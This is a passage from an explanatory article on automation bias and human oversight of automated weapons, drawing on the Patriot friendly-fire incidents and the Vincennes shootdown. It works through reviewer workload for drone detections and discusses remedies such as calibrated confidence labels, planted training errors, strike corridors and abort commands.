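- The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to match. It also wanted better links between air-defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and a repair of the main IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in exercises.
- The British recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after each take-off.

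Training had also been too narrow. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had become worse at tracking everything else in the air. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

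### Eighteen detections a minute

The crew that fired on the Tornado had one minute to assess one aircraft. A person reviewing detections from several drones may have only seconds for each. If six drones each send three detections a minute, one reviewer has to check 18 a minute, or one about every 3.3 seconds. Participants in the aircraft experiments had two to three times as long to study each picture, and only three features to look for.

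There are several ways to gain time, but each has a cost:

| Change | Detections per reviewer per minute | Time for each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3.3 seconds | |
| Software hides the half with the lowest scores | 9 | 6.7 seconds | It also hides real vehicles, especially camouflaged ones |
| Software merges repeated sightings, assuming three per object | 6 | 10 seconds | It may merge an ambulance with the tank parked beside it |
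| Three reviewers share the work | 6 | 10 seconds | The army needs two more trained people, and nobody sees everything |
| The drones search at a third of the speed | 6 | 10 seconds | The search takes three times as long, and targets may leave |
| Three reviewers, with merging | 2 | 30 seconds | The costs of both |

A single reviewer can also take ten seconds over each detection, but then handles only six a minute while another 12 join the queue. After ten minutes, 120 detections are waiting, which is 20 minutes' work. By the time the reviewer reaches the last one, a vehicle driving at 5 metres a second could be 6 km away.

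It is better to spend less time on the obvious objects. If 17 of the 18 are clearly tractors or sheds and the reviewer rejects each in two seconds, 26 seconds remain for the one that might be a howitzer. The reviewer will sometimes reject a real target too quickly. That is usually less serious than approving a false one, because a drone may find the howitzer again, but nobody can undo a strike on an ambulance.

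Too few alarms can also be a problem. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the home of the army's air-defence school, asked researchers how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's answer is that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems.

### Measures that help the reviewer

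Software can show how uncertain it is. But a label such as "howitzer, 87%" is useful only if about 87% of the objects with that score are howitzers, and an army would have to measure this with its own cameras. The cadets took account of how well tested their adviser was, but the researchers told them this in a sentence, not as a percentage.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose reducing the machine's authority as uncertainty rises. They tested this only in a computer model of a person and an AI planning an attack on an air-defence network, and chose the starting values for trust and workload themselves. Even in the model, the arrangement worked for about half an hour, and then trust collapsed before the controls could properly adjust the machine's authority.

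Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Kahn and colleagues draw on a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, to argue that the most effective designs instead make people question the machine's output and verify it independently.

One way to encourage verification is to have reviewers identify an object before they see the machine's label, as the participants did in both experiments. This adds only a few seconds per picture. A second, independent source also helps, but somebody should check beforehand that it works. For example, an allied tank company could confirm that its position appears on the gunners' map before it drives into their area, much as the British wanted aircraft to check their IFF after take-off.

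Trainers can plant errors in a reviewer's feed, such as an allied tank labelled as hostile, and count how many the reviewer catches, which would also give an army a figure to publish. After 2003, the US Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Trainers therefore need to keep changing the errors, or crews will memorise the exercises rather than learn to spot mistakes. Hawley also thinks that soldiers leave these jobs before they become truly proficient, which extra lessons alone won't fix.

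Limits on where and when strikes are allowed spare the reviewer some decisions. A commander can forbid strikes along an allied column's route until the column has passed, as with safe corridors for aircraft. An approval can also expire after two minutes, so that the guns don't fire at a place the target has left. The evidence for such limits comes mostly from the judgement of inquiries, not from experiments. The British board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriots were. However, an enemy who discovers a protected corridor can hide in it.

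An abort command gives the reviewer another chance to stop a drone or guided missile after approving the strike, though not an ordinary shell. The command can be short enough to get through on a link too weak for video, and the control station can repeat it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of arriving and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will arrive 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But a jammer may block all ten. Designers can instead make the weapon break off unless it keeps receiving permission, but then the enemy can stop every attack by jamming the link. Someone also still has to notice the mistake in time. Patriot operators could abort an interceptor in flight, but nobody did before it hit the F/A-18.

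Some of these measures are hard to add later. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Patriot's history supports this, since its manufacturer left feedback and evaluation until development was nearly complete, according to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024). Exercises like Project Convergence could let soldiers test a reviewer's screen while engineers can still change it.

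### When the machine is right and the people are wrong

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine has the right information. In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might.

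Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. Ding's account suggests the crew may have misread the data instead. The display didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. An engineer had argued for a direct indicator in the 1970s. Only four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. The system may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft without alerting the crew.

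Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the army's approach to the Patriot as biased towards the system and the navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. Both approaches led to deaths on aircraft that should not have been shot down, so telling crews to trust the machine less isn't enough.

Tighter human control can also leave a force undefended. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile hits, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took the Patriot out of combat. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

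The right amount of human control depends partly on the threat. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automating the Patriot would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. If 20 attack drones approach a tank company within a minute, a person approving each defensive shot has three seconds per drone, and the company could lose several tanks if that person hesitates. A battery about to shell a parked vehicle beside a village can usually take another minute to check.
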